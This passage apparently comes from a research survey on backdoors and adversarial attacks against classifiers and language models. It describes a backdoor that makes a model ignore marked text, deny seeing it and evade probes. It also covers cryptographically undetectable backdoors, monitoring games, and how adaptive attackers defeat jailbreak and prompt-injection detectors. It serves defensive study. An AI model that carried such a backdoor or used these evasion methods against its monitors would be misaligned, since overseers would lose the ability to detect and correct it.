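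In one set of tests on image classifiers, defences scored higher when attackers used more poison. The score adds 1 to the reduction in attack success, subtracts the loss in ordinary accuracy and halves the result, so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.63 at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 0.93 at 5%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, since a weak attack has less success for a defence to remove. For example, a perfect defence against a backdoor that works 30% of the time scores only 0.65.

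### Hiding from probes can disturb attention

In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich studied a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between certain markers. A model that reviews contracts, for example, could skip a marked clause and report nothing unusual. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model and get the markers into the documents it reads.

In simpler versions of the attack, the model denied having seen the text but still represented its content internally. A probe with 40 possible answers identified the hidden content 57% of the time in one version and 79% in another, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Russinovich then built a hardened version to hide the content from probes as well and planted it in six models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters.

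The hardened attack left a different trace, in the model's attention. Russinovich measured how strongly the model attended to the marked passage when processing later text, then divided this by how strongly it attended to an equally long passage just before the marked one.

| Model | Probe accuracy, hardened attack | Attention ratio, original model | Attention ratio, hardened attack |
|---|---|---|---|
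| Gemma-3-4B | 2.7% | 1.97 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.6% | 1.59 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.2% | 1.60 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-32B | 2.8% | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Coder-80B | 4.5% | 1.63 | 0.0002 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2.7% | 1.69 | 0.43 |

Probes did little better than guessing on any of the six models, but the attention ratio was always far below that of the original. The hardened attack was also stronger than the simpler one. Under the simpler attack, Gemma-4-31B still retrieved 23% of facts in the marked text, and its attention ratio of 1.01 was within the range of ordinary models. Under the hardened attack, it retrieved none, and the ratio fell to 0.17. The stronger attack was therefore easier to detect from the attention ratio but harder to detect with probes.

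For this backdoor, the harm and the trace are closely related because a model can hardly use a passage it pays no attention to, but most backdoors don't have to suppress attention. Even for this one, the harm and the trace don't always occur together. When Russinovich trained a model to ignore the marked text without trying to hide it from probes, the ratio stayed near normal at 1.90, but a probe could read the hidden content perfectly.

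Three attempts to evade both checks failed. One destroyed the backdoor and much of the model's general ability, and another left both the probe signal and the abnormal attention ratio in place. The third brought the ratio in Gemma-3-4B back to a normal 1.20, but the model could then retrieve 97% of the marked facts, so the backdoor no longer worked. In Qwen3.5-4B, the third attempt restored normal attention, but the model still missed 29% of the facts, so some of the attack survived. Russinovich doesn't claim that the tradeoff is fundamental.

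The attention check also depends on knowing what the markers might be. When the defender tested 192 candidate pairs, the true pair showed the largest disturbance in every suspect model. A search without candidates never found the markers, because nearly all wrong guesses looked equally normal. The same problem arises with harshly trained classifiers, whose trace is obvious at the right place but doesn't help a defender who is searching elsewhere to find it.

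### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Anomaly detectors rely on a backdoor making the model do something internally unusual. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this for triggers learned in pretraining, the model's initial training on large amounts of text. They studied three Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers had planted harmless triggers, sequences of three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French or German.

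The researchers looked for the attention heads that carry out the switch. Each layer of a large model has many of these small units, which move information between tokens. The researchers ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French or German word became. They then did the same with text already in French or German to find the heads that normally control the output language.

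For each model and language, the two lists shared three to six of their ten most important heads. Dividing the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both lists gives an overlap between 0.18 and 0.43, while chance would give less than 0.01. The trigger apparently works partly through the same components that the model uses when it writes in another language for ordinary reasons.

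A detector that compares activations with normal ones might therefore miss the change of language, because the model often uses those heads the same way on normal inputs. Lasnier and colleagues call this a blind spot in anomaly detection. If they're right, a backdoor could be very reliable without producing unusual activations where it acts, and strengthening it might only make the model use a normal component more consistently.

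But they didn't run an anomaly detector on these models, so the blind spot is an inference. The overlap is also partial, since at least four of the ten leading trigger heads were not on the list for ordinary language. Information about the trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's layers, before the output was determined. A detector might find something unusual in those layers. The hardened attack in Russinovich's experiments also left a faint signal in the early layers of some models.

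*LLM Forensics* (2026), another study of language-switching triggers, supports this distinction. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from similar prompts almost perfectly, but the features that responded to a trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Other features carried the signal onward, and suppressing some of these stopped the model from switching languages. A trigger can therefore be easy to detect in one part of a model even if the resulting behaviour looks ordinary in another. Researchers who already know the trigger can find the right features more easily than an auditor who doesn't.

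Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary circuits, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* offers a hint that some do. Adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation resemble that of a harmless request. A detector built only from examples of harmless requests could accept the triggered request as normal, and the closer the resemblance, the more normal the request would look.

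Defenders may be able to exploit this reuse by monitoring the components that control a known behaviour and checking whether the input explains that behaviour, rather than looking for any unusual activation. For example, they could flag a switch to German when nothing in an English prompt calls for one. Disabling the components instead could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features shared by backdoors with different effects, such as unlocking harmful answers, forcing refusals or misclassifying sentiment. They found five features that changed in at least two of three backdoors, and suppressing or amplifying these features often changed the behaviour of other backdoors. They also trained a detector on one jailbreak backdoor and used it to detect triggered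 prompts in six models with different backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which is better than chance but too low to rely on when false alarms must be rare. The shared features had less influence over a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, although backdoors of that kind can also be reliable. The researchers did not test the detector against attackers who try to avoid the shared features.

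## Can a backdoor be both strong and provably undetectable?

A backdoor can be both strong and provably undetectable in some kinds of model. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that works on every input and that no practical test of the model will find. In one construction from 2026, stronger backdoors are also better hidden. But the proofs apply only to models much simpler than a chatbot or to defenders who see only a model's answers. An attacker who can only mislabel training data doesn't get the same protection.

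### What a proof of undetectability covers

Suppose an auditor receives a model and must decide whether its trainer was honest. Training involves random choices, so honest and dishonest training each produce a distribution of possible models. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between these two distributions is close to zero, because then no test can do much better than guessing, however long it runs.

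A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can tell the distributions apart. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The distance between the distributions may still be close to 1, so an auditor with unlimited time could succeed, for example by trying every possible secret key. Both definitions also depend on whether the auditor can only send inputs and read the answers (black-box access) or also has the weights (white-box access).

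A monitor runs alongside the model and checks whether each input activates a backdoor. It may succeed where an audit fails, because the attacker has to reveal a trigger to use it.

### A backdoor locked with a signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to secretly sell approvals by telling customers which insignificant digits of their application to change.

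It can do this with a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The secret key produces a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't efficiently forge one, even after seeing valid signatures on other messages. The company adds this check to an ordinary classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. The classifier gives the answer the company wants if the signature is valid, and its ordinary answer otherwise.

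The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered classifier differs from the ordinary one. If signatures are 256 bits long and each message has one valid signature, a random guess has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. The bank's tests therefore won't reveal the backdoor, even though it works every time, on any application. Customers who have used it can't make new triggers for their friends. Further training doesn't necessarily remove it either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, and the rebuilt network is about the same size and one layer deeper.

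So the attacker can hide the backdoor from a black-box auditor without weakening it. But the construction does not disguise the signature check in the model's weights. An auditor who recognised the check there would know that the model had a backdoor, and could copy the public key and run the same check on every incoming application to catch each use.

Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler model, called random Fourier features, to hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights. The trainer draws the weights of the model's one hidden layer at random and never adjusts them, so only the output layer learns from data. A dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting weights from an honest trainer's, including spectral methods like the one Tran and colleagues developed for finding poisoned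 data. Yet adding a secret list of numbers to any input flips the classifier's answer. This backdoor is easy to copy because anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the secret.

### Strength as an advantage over outsiders

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a further weakness in the Fourier construction. Someone who doesn't know the secret can efficiently find better manipulated inputs than the ones the secret provides, so the backdoor works but gives its owner no advantage.

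They therefore measure strength by comparison with an outsider. They also study a different kind of manipulation, in which two different inputs produce nearly the same output. A system that compares outputs to notice altered files, for instance, could then miss an alteration. Their definition is

backdoor strength = smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve / largest output difference the key holder ever gets

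The outsider may pick any two different inputs, while the key holder must find a partner for every input. If the outsider can't get below 0.5 and the key holder never goes above 0.001, the strength is 500. The Fourier construction has a strength below one. Strength is largely unrelated to the attack success rate, since a backdoor can work every time and still have a strength below one if outsiders can do as well without it.

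### Why strength and concealment can improve together

The models that Bogdanov and colleagues study begin with a layer that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, using random weights. They prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a secret for which, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

total variation distance from honest models ≤ √(m/n)

backdoor strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

β is the distortion of the later layers, defined as the largest factor by which they stretch the difference between any two inputs, divided by the smallest. With m = 100, all constants set to 1 and no distortion (β = 1), the bounds are as follows.

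| Inputs n | n/m | √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | 2^(n/m) / √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.08 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 0.20 | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

As the ratio n/m rises from 4 to 100, the backdoor goes from useless to extremely strong, and the distance falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The logarithmic factor in the full bound would raise that final distance to about 0.21, but the trend is the same.

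For example, when m = 1, the first layer is a single weighted sum of the inputs, and the secret is a choice of plus or minus one for each input that makes the sum almost zero. Adding these values to the inputs hardly changes what the later layers receive. With 100 inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices of sign, so some almost certainly make honestly drawn weights nearly cancel, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the choices that bring the sum closest to zero. The dishonest trainer chooses the signs first and then draws weights that nearly cancel with those signs.

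Honestly trained models therefore contain secrets just as good, and the attacker's advantage is knowing one. With more compression, these models contain better secrets, so the attacker can plant a stronger one without making the model unusual. A stronger attack doesn't have to change a model more when it exploits a weakness that every such model already has.

The backdoor leaves a small trace in the first-layer weights, whose squares add up to slightly less on average than in an honest model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that computes this sum. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, it averages a million in honest models and about 100 less in backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. At a 1% false positive rate, the test would catch about 1.2% of backdoored models. To reach 75% recall, an auditor would need to combine the results from about 1,800 models from the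 same dishonest trainer, each with its own secret. No other test can do much better, because the distance bound is tight up to the logarithmic factor.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires the first layer to keep its random weights throughout training. The later layers can't magnify small differences or shrink large ones too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The attacker also can't choose the model's output, and can only use the secret to change an input while keeping the output nearly the same.

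Distortion in the later layers can cancel the guarantee. Many networks use an activation function called the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, often 0.01. In the full theorem, each layer then divides the guaranteed strength by 100, even if its weights cause no distortion. At n/m = 100, the guaranteed strength would be about 13 for a network of 13 layers, but below one for a network of 14. The actual strength might be higher, since this is only a lower bound.

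Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers. They couldn't use an ordinary classifier with ten categories, because narrowing to ten outputs would violate the condition on later layers. Their first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, a ratio of about 3. At that ratio, 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is about 448, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage. They still brought the outputs for an image and its altered version orders of magnitude closer together than the outputs for different images of the same kind of clothing. They didn't establish how far this network was from an honest one.

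They also tested single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted secret produced an output of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods only got the output down to between 0.03 and 0.13. The secret's output was more than a hundred million times smaller, a much larger advantage than the theorem guarantees for layers of this shape.

An untampered layer of that shape would almost never contain such a good secret, so an auditor with unlimited time could search for one and treat its existence as proof of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that this makes such backdoors statistically detectable, but think it plausible that no efficient test can find them. They haven't proved this, and it can't hold at every strength, because a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices will recover the planted secret if it is good enough.

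Both this backdoor and the Fourier one depend on the trainer controlling the random numbers, so the customer can also defend against them by removing that control. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. The customer would also need proof that the trainer had used those numbers and followed the agreed algorithm. This works when the customer is only renting computing power, but it is much harder when the trainer also designs the model.

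### Catching the trigger in use

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a monitor can succeed where an auditor fails. They define a game for models that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
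4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to decide which.

A class of models is defendable if the defender has a strategy that nearly always wins, whatever the attacker does. The defender can inspect the model it receives but never sees the other one.

The random draw matters because nothing else distinguishes an original model from a backdoored one. Suppose that every model in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original model, it could pick an original that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored model that answers 1 on a different random input. In either case, the defender would almost always see a model that answers 1 on a random input, along with an input on which it answers 0, and could only guess which model it had. Christiano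 and colleagues prevent this by making the attacker choose the original model before the trigger is drawn.

For a defender with unlimited computing time, they prove that

best possible confidence = 1 − constant × VC dimension × ε

with a minimum of one half, which the defender can always reach by guessing. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided the points aren't in a row, but no set of four points allows all sixteen divisions. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore 3.

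The defender learns a replacement for the suspect model from random inputs labeled by that model, uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the suspect model's answer. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. A backdoor is an exception to the model's general pattern, so predictions based on that pattern should differ from the backdoored answer.

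This works only if most sets of examples contain no altered inputs, which limits each set to about 1/(5ε) examples. If an attacker changes more inputs, the defender must learn from fewer examples, which makes the predictions worse. For a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound in the proof gives at least 98.5% confidence if the backdoor changes one input in a million, and 85% if it changes one in 100,000. At one in 10,000, the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

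A backdoor that changes more inputs is easier for an auditor to come across in random testing, but harder to confirm from a single input by the method above. If it changes one input in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the chance that 10,000 random tests hit an altered input rises from 1% to 63%. The auditor would still have to know the right answer to notice the change.

The general strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient one exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence is even faster. A decision tree classifies an input using a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender only has to count the questions used for the suspicious input. If the backdoor changes fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, then the original or the backdoored tree must use at least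 20 questions for the trigger. In an original tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of needing that many, so a long series of questions suggests that the tree is backdoored.

Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs produced the scrambled version. The attacker changes the circuit's output on one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs. An efficient defender who has the whole circuit and the trigger can then do essentially no better than guess, although a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

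The original circuit in this proof produces answers that look random, so the defender has no independent way to know the right answer to the trigger. A chatbot that gives weapons instructions when triggered is easier to catch, because a classifier can check the answer. The result is more relevant to backdoors whose harm doesn't show in the answer, such as one that causes a loan to be wrongly approved.

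A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds a little noise to many copies of each input and averages the model's answers. This cancels any trigger that changes the input by less than the added noise. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

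### What this means for language models

The signature backdoor could in principle be added to any classifier, including a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. A company that offers a model only through its own service could hide one from every user. The statistical result by Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't carry over in the same way. Text consists of discrete tokens, as the theorem requires, but developers ordinarily train a transformer's first layer, and the later layers don't preserve distances as the theorem requires. The circuit result rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit of a given size, but it doesn't imply that a transformer trained on text is hard to defend. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction.

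Researchers have also built cryptographic backdoors for language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights in 2024. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, another 2024 construction, by Kalavasis and colleagues, covers some language models and hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights. However, it relies on obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use, and even models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

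All these attackers do more than poison data. Kaneko proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If a model can learn the rule by training on the poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by the same training. If no efficient method can learn the rule, poisoning can't plant it.

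Kaneko tested this on four language models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply every number by a secret weight, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The table gives accuracy at telling triggers from other lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

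| Rule | Attacker's model, training lists | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new lists. The attacker could hide the rule only by choosing one that the model couldn't learn either. Strength and concealment therefore conflict in transformers, but only for this kind of poisoning and this kind of concealment.

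The defender also needs examples of triggers, which an auditor may not have. Kaneko tried to obtain some with PICCOLO, a trigger reconstruction method. The backdoors activated only when a prompt contained every string in a secret set. The defender reliably recovered the rule for sets of up to eight strings but mostly failed at ten. The proof also leaves open whether an auditor can tell that a model has a backdoor at all.

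### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

The proofs rest on different assumptions.

| Result | What must be hard |
|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | Reversing some one-way function |
| Random Fourier features | Worst-case problems on general lattices |
| Strength of the compressing-layer backdoor | Worst-case problems on general lattices |
| No efficient defence for circuits | Reversing a one-way function and undoing obfuscation |

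A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard problems involve finding unusually short steps between points. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that one of its models had found for some of these problems. The algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure of module lattices, which several new encryption standards use. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that two structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but that the general ones apparently still do. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also writes that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

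CIRG, a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work in advance, reached a similar view. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other results in the same release strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which the backdoor proofs use, so the new algorithm doesn't undermine those proofs.

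A more speculative challenge is Smart's (2026) *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a derivation ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting. It assumes a theorem from other recent preprints and extends its attack from structured problems to general lattices. The document describes itself as material for mathematical review, not a practical attack. Even if the derivation is correct, the attack's running time grows faster than any polynomial, so it wouldn't contradict the assumption behind the main theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues.

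Anthropic and OpenAI also announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the companies didn't name the algorithms. A break in one signature scheme would expose backdoors that use it, but an attacker could switch to another scheme, because the signature argument needs only some one-way function.

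If someone found an efficient attack on general lattices, auditors could detect the Fourier backdoor, because its concealment depends on the assumption that no such attack exists. The compressing-layer backdoor would stay hidden, because its distance bound holds without that assumption. But its strength would no longer be guaranteed, since outsiders might be able to find equally good pairs of inputs themselves.

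## Can defenders rely on the tension once attackers adapt?

Defenders can't count on a detector to keep catching strong attacks once attackers have designed around it. Since 2017, researchers have re-tested dozens of published defences against attackers who knew how they worked, and most failed. Attackers often gave up little to evade a detector, though finding an attack that evades it can take more effort. If they have to search on a company's own service, they need time, money and sometimes hundreds of thousands of attempts, which the company may notice even if it can't recognise the finished attack.

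### The record since 2017

The longest record of attackers adapting to detection comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers struggled to build classifiers that resist such images, so several groups tried to detect them instead, assuming that the alteration must leave a trace.

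*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors of adversarial examples against three attackers. The first didn't know that a detector existed, the second knew how the detector had been trained but didn't have the trained detector, and the third had complete copies of the classifier and the detector. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. None of the ten withstood the third attacker.

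Carlini and Wagner also measured how much more an attacker has to alter an image to get it past a detector. The table gives the average size of the alteration, as a distance between the original and altered pixels.

| What the detector examines | Images | Without the detector | Evading the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, using a second network | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| The classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.169 | 0.227 |
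| How common the image's internal features are | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Whether randomised copies of the classifier agree | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Whether randomised copies of the classifier agree | CIFAR-10 photographs | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

Every detector in the table forced the attacker to make a larger alteration, so there was some tension between success and stealth. But on the photographs, people still couldn't see an alteration five times as large. The largest alterations began to show only on the digits. If an attacker cares only about fooling people and the detector, a larger alteration is no drawback as long as people can't see it.

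Some of the traces had little to do with attacks in general. One detector worked on the digits because typical attacks changed the edge pixels, which are almost always blank in those images. The same measurement showed no difference between original and altered photographs. Another detector flagged images with unusual internal features, but 80% of the altered photographs looked more normal by that measure than the originals.

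Later work found the same problem. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen more defences, but cautioned that a technique isn't necessarily worthless because its original test was flawed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve defences that protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attackers' access ranged from the model's full weights to its answers alone, and none of the defences withstood the attacks.

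### When a detector's results imply too much

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly, if computing time doesn't matter. Many researchers had thought detection was easier.

Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly and, for every image within a distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr calls such a detector robust at distance ε. A classifier, which can't reject anything, is robust at a given distance if it labels every image within that distance correctly. The theorem turns a detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The new classifier handles an altered image in two steps:

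1. Run the detector on the altered image. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

If the altered image is within ε/2 of x, the search always finds an image the detector accepts, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the new classifier gives the correct label. The search can take impractically long for a neural network, but it needs no extra training data.

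Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every image within ε/2 of a differently labelled one. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect ten errors can correct five.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One paper from 2019 claimed that its detector protected 75% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 2.9. If so, a slow classifier could protect 75% at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. For papers that give only recall and a false positive rate, Tramèr used

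share of images protected ≥ 1 − (ordinary error rate + false positive rate + miss rate)

Another detector had rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies that it protected at least 56% of images. The best classifier at half the distance protected 10%.

The theorem doesn't prove such claims false, since a very slow classifier might do better. Tramèr considers this unlikely because a shortage of data, rather than of computing time, seems to limit robust classifiers. Most of the papers also tested only fixed attacks and assumed the results would hold for others. When the figures are mathematically proven, detectors and classifiers match closely. One certified classifier protects 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a certain distance, and a certified detector protects 37% at twice that distance.

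The theorem doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks because it assumes that the attacker can make only small changes and that the correct label is the same everywhere near x. A jailbreaker can rewrite a prompt completely, and adding "not" can reverse what a prompt asks for. Still, a service can refuse whatever its detector flags, so a detector that caught nearly every possible jailbreak with few false alarms would effectively solve jailbreaking. If a paper reports near-perfect recall on a fixed collection of prompts, its detector almost certainly doesn't meet that standard.

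### What makes a test convincing

Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. A test without this assumption measures only how well the detector works against attackers who don't know about it or don't try to evade it.

Even an informed attacker may fail for reasons unrelated to the detector, which can make the detector look more robust than it is. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector that compares randomised copies of a classifier, it still caught 60% of the altered images. They then found that their search had used a poor measure of progress, and the corrected attack worked 98% of the time.

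*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to test whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. The tester modifies the defence so that at least one input is certain to fool the model and evade the detector, then checks whether the attack can find such an input. In an inverted version, the attack has to find an input that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector cannot deliberately evade or trigger it. If an attack fails either test, its failure against the real defence is no evidence that the defence works.

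A convincing test also states how many queries, how much computing time or how many hours of work the attacker was allowed. Readers need that limit to judge whether an attack failed because the detector was strong or because the search was short. PIShield's test, for example, stopped after 100 steps. Readers also need the limit to judge who could carry out a successful attack. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail at all. Their results therefore don't measure how much protection those defences give against someone with little money or patience.

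Finally, the test should count attempts that both achieve the attacker's aim and escape detection. The invented figures below show why separate rates for success and detection aren't enough.

| Outcome of 100 attempts | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and escapes detection | 50 | 10 |
| Succeeds but the detector flags it | 10 | 50 |
| Fails and escapes detection | 0 | 40 |
| Fails and the detector flags it | 40 | 0 |

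Two attacks can have the same 60% success rate and the same 50% detector recall, yet one can succeed undetected five times as often as the other. If a share s of attempts succeeds and a share e escapes detection, the share that does both is at least s + e − 1 and at most the smaller of s and e. With s = 0.6 and e = 0.5, between 10% and 50% of attempts succeed undetected.

Reporting only one of the two rates is even less informative. An attacker can escape detection by sending a harmless request, so a high evasion rate may mean the attack no longer works. A high success rate may come from attempts that the detector would have blocked. Recall over all attempts can also mislead, because the detector may be catching mostly failed attempts. Among successful attempts only, the detector's recall is 17% against attack A and 83% against attack B.

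Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting recall at a false positive rate of 1%, but that rate is far too high for a large service.

### False alarms at scale

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours. In general,

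share of alarms that are real = aR / [aR + (1 − a)F]

where a is the share of requests that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. When attacks are this rare, better recall hardly improves the result. Perfect recall would add ten real alarms to the 90. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would remove about 9,500 false ones, and about 15% of the remaining alarms would be real.

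To get so few false alarms from the same detector, the service has to raise the threshold, which also gives attackers more room.

A second stage can reduce false alarms without such a high threshold. A detector that uses little computation screens every request, and a slower, more accurate one checks only the requests the first flags. The first stage can flag more requests because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal. The table applies this to the same million requests. In every two-stage row, the second detector catches 90% of the attacks that reach it.

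| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector (90% recall, 1% false positives) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The same, then a second that wrongly flags 1% of what it checks | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| The same, then a second that wrongly flags 50% of what it checks | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| A looser first stage (99% recall, 5% false positives), then a second that wrongly flags 1% | 89 | 500 | 15% |

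In the last row, the service catches nearly as many attacks as it does with one detector but refuses a twentieth as many harmless requests. The slower detector has to check only about 5% of the traffic.

These benefits depend on the two detectors making different mistakes. In the third row, they make similar ones. For example, both might flag a nurse's question about overdoses. The second detector might flag only 1% of ordinary traffic but half of the harmless requests that the first wrongly flagged, so it would remove only half of the first detector's false alarms.

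The same is true of missed attacks. Suppose a service refuses a request if either of two detectors flags it, and each detector misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of attacks, although false alarms nearly double. If they miss the same attacks, the second detector catches no additional ones. In the two-stage arrangement, where both must flag a request, the attacker needs to evade only one. Designers therefore have to choose between reducing false alarms and making the attacker evade both detectors.

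*Constitutional Classifiers++* partly avoids this choice by averaging the scores of its probe and its classifier in the second stage. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe's and classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. These results are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to score it. The data were also fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for prompts that both detectors miss, so the detectors' errors may coincide more often on new attacks.

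Kramár and colleagues built a two-stage system that consults a language model only when the probe is uncertain. It made fewer errors than the language model alone and used about a fiftieth of the computation. It did little to stop adaptive attacks, for which they suggest measures that deal with users rather than single prompts.

### Attacks take more work on some systems

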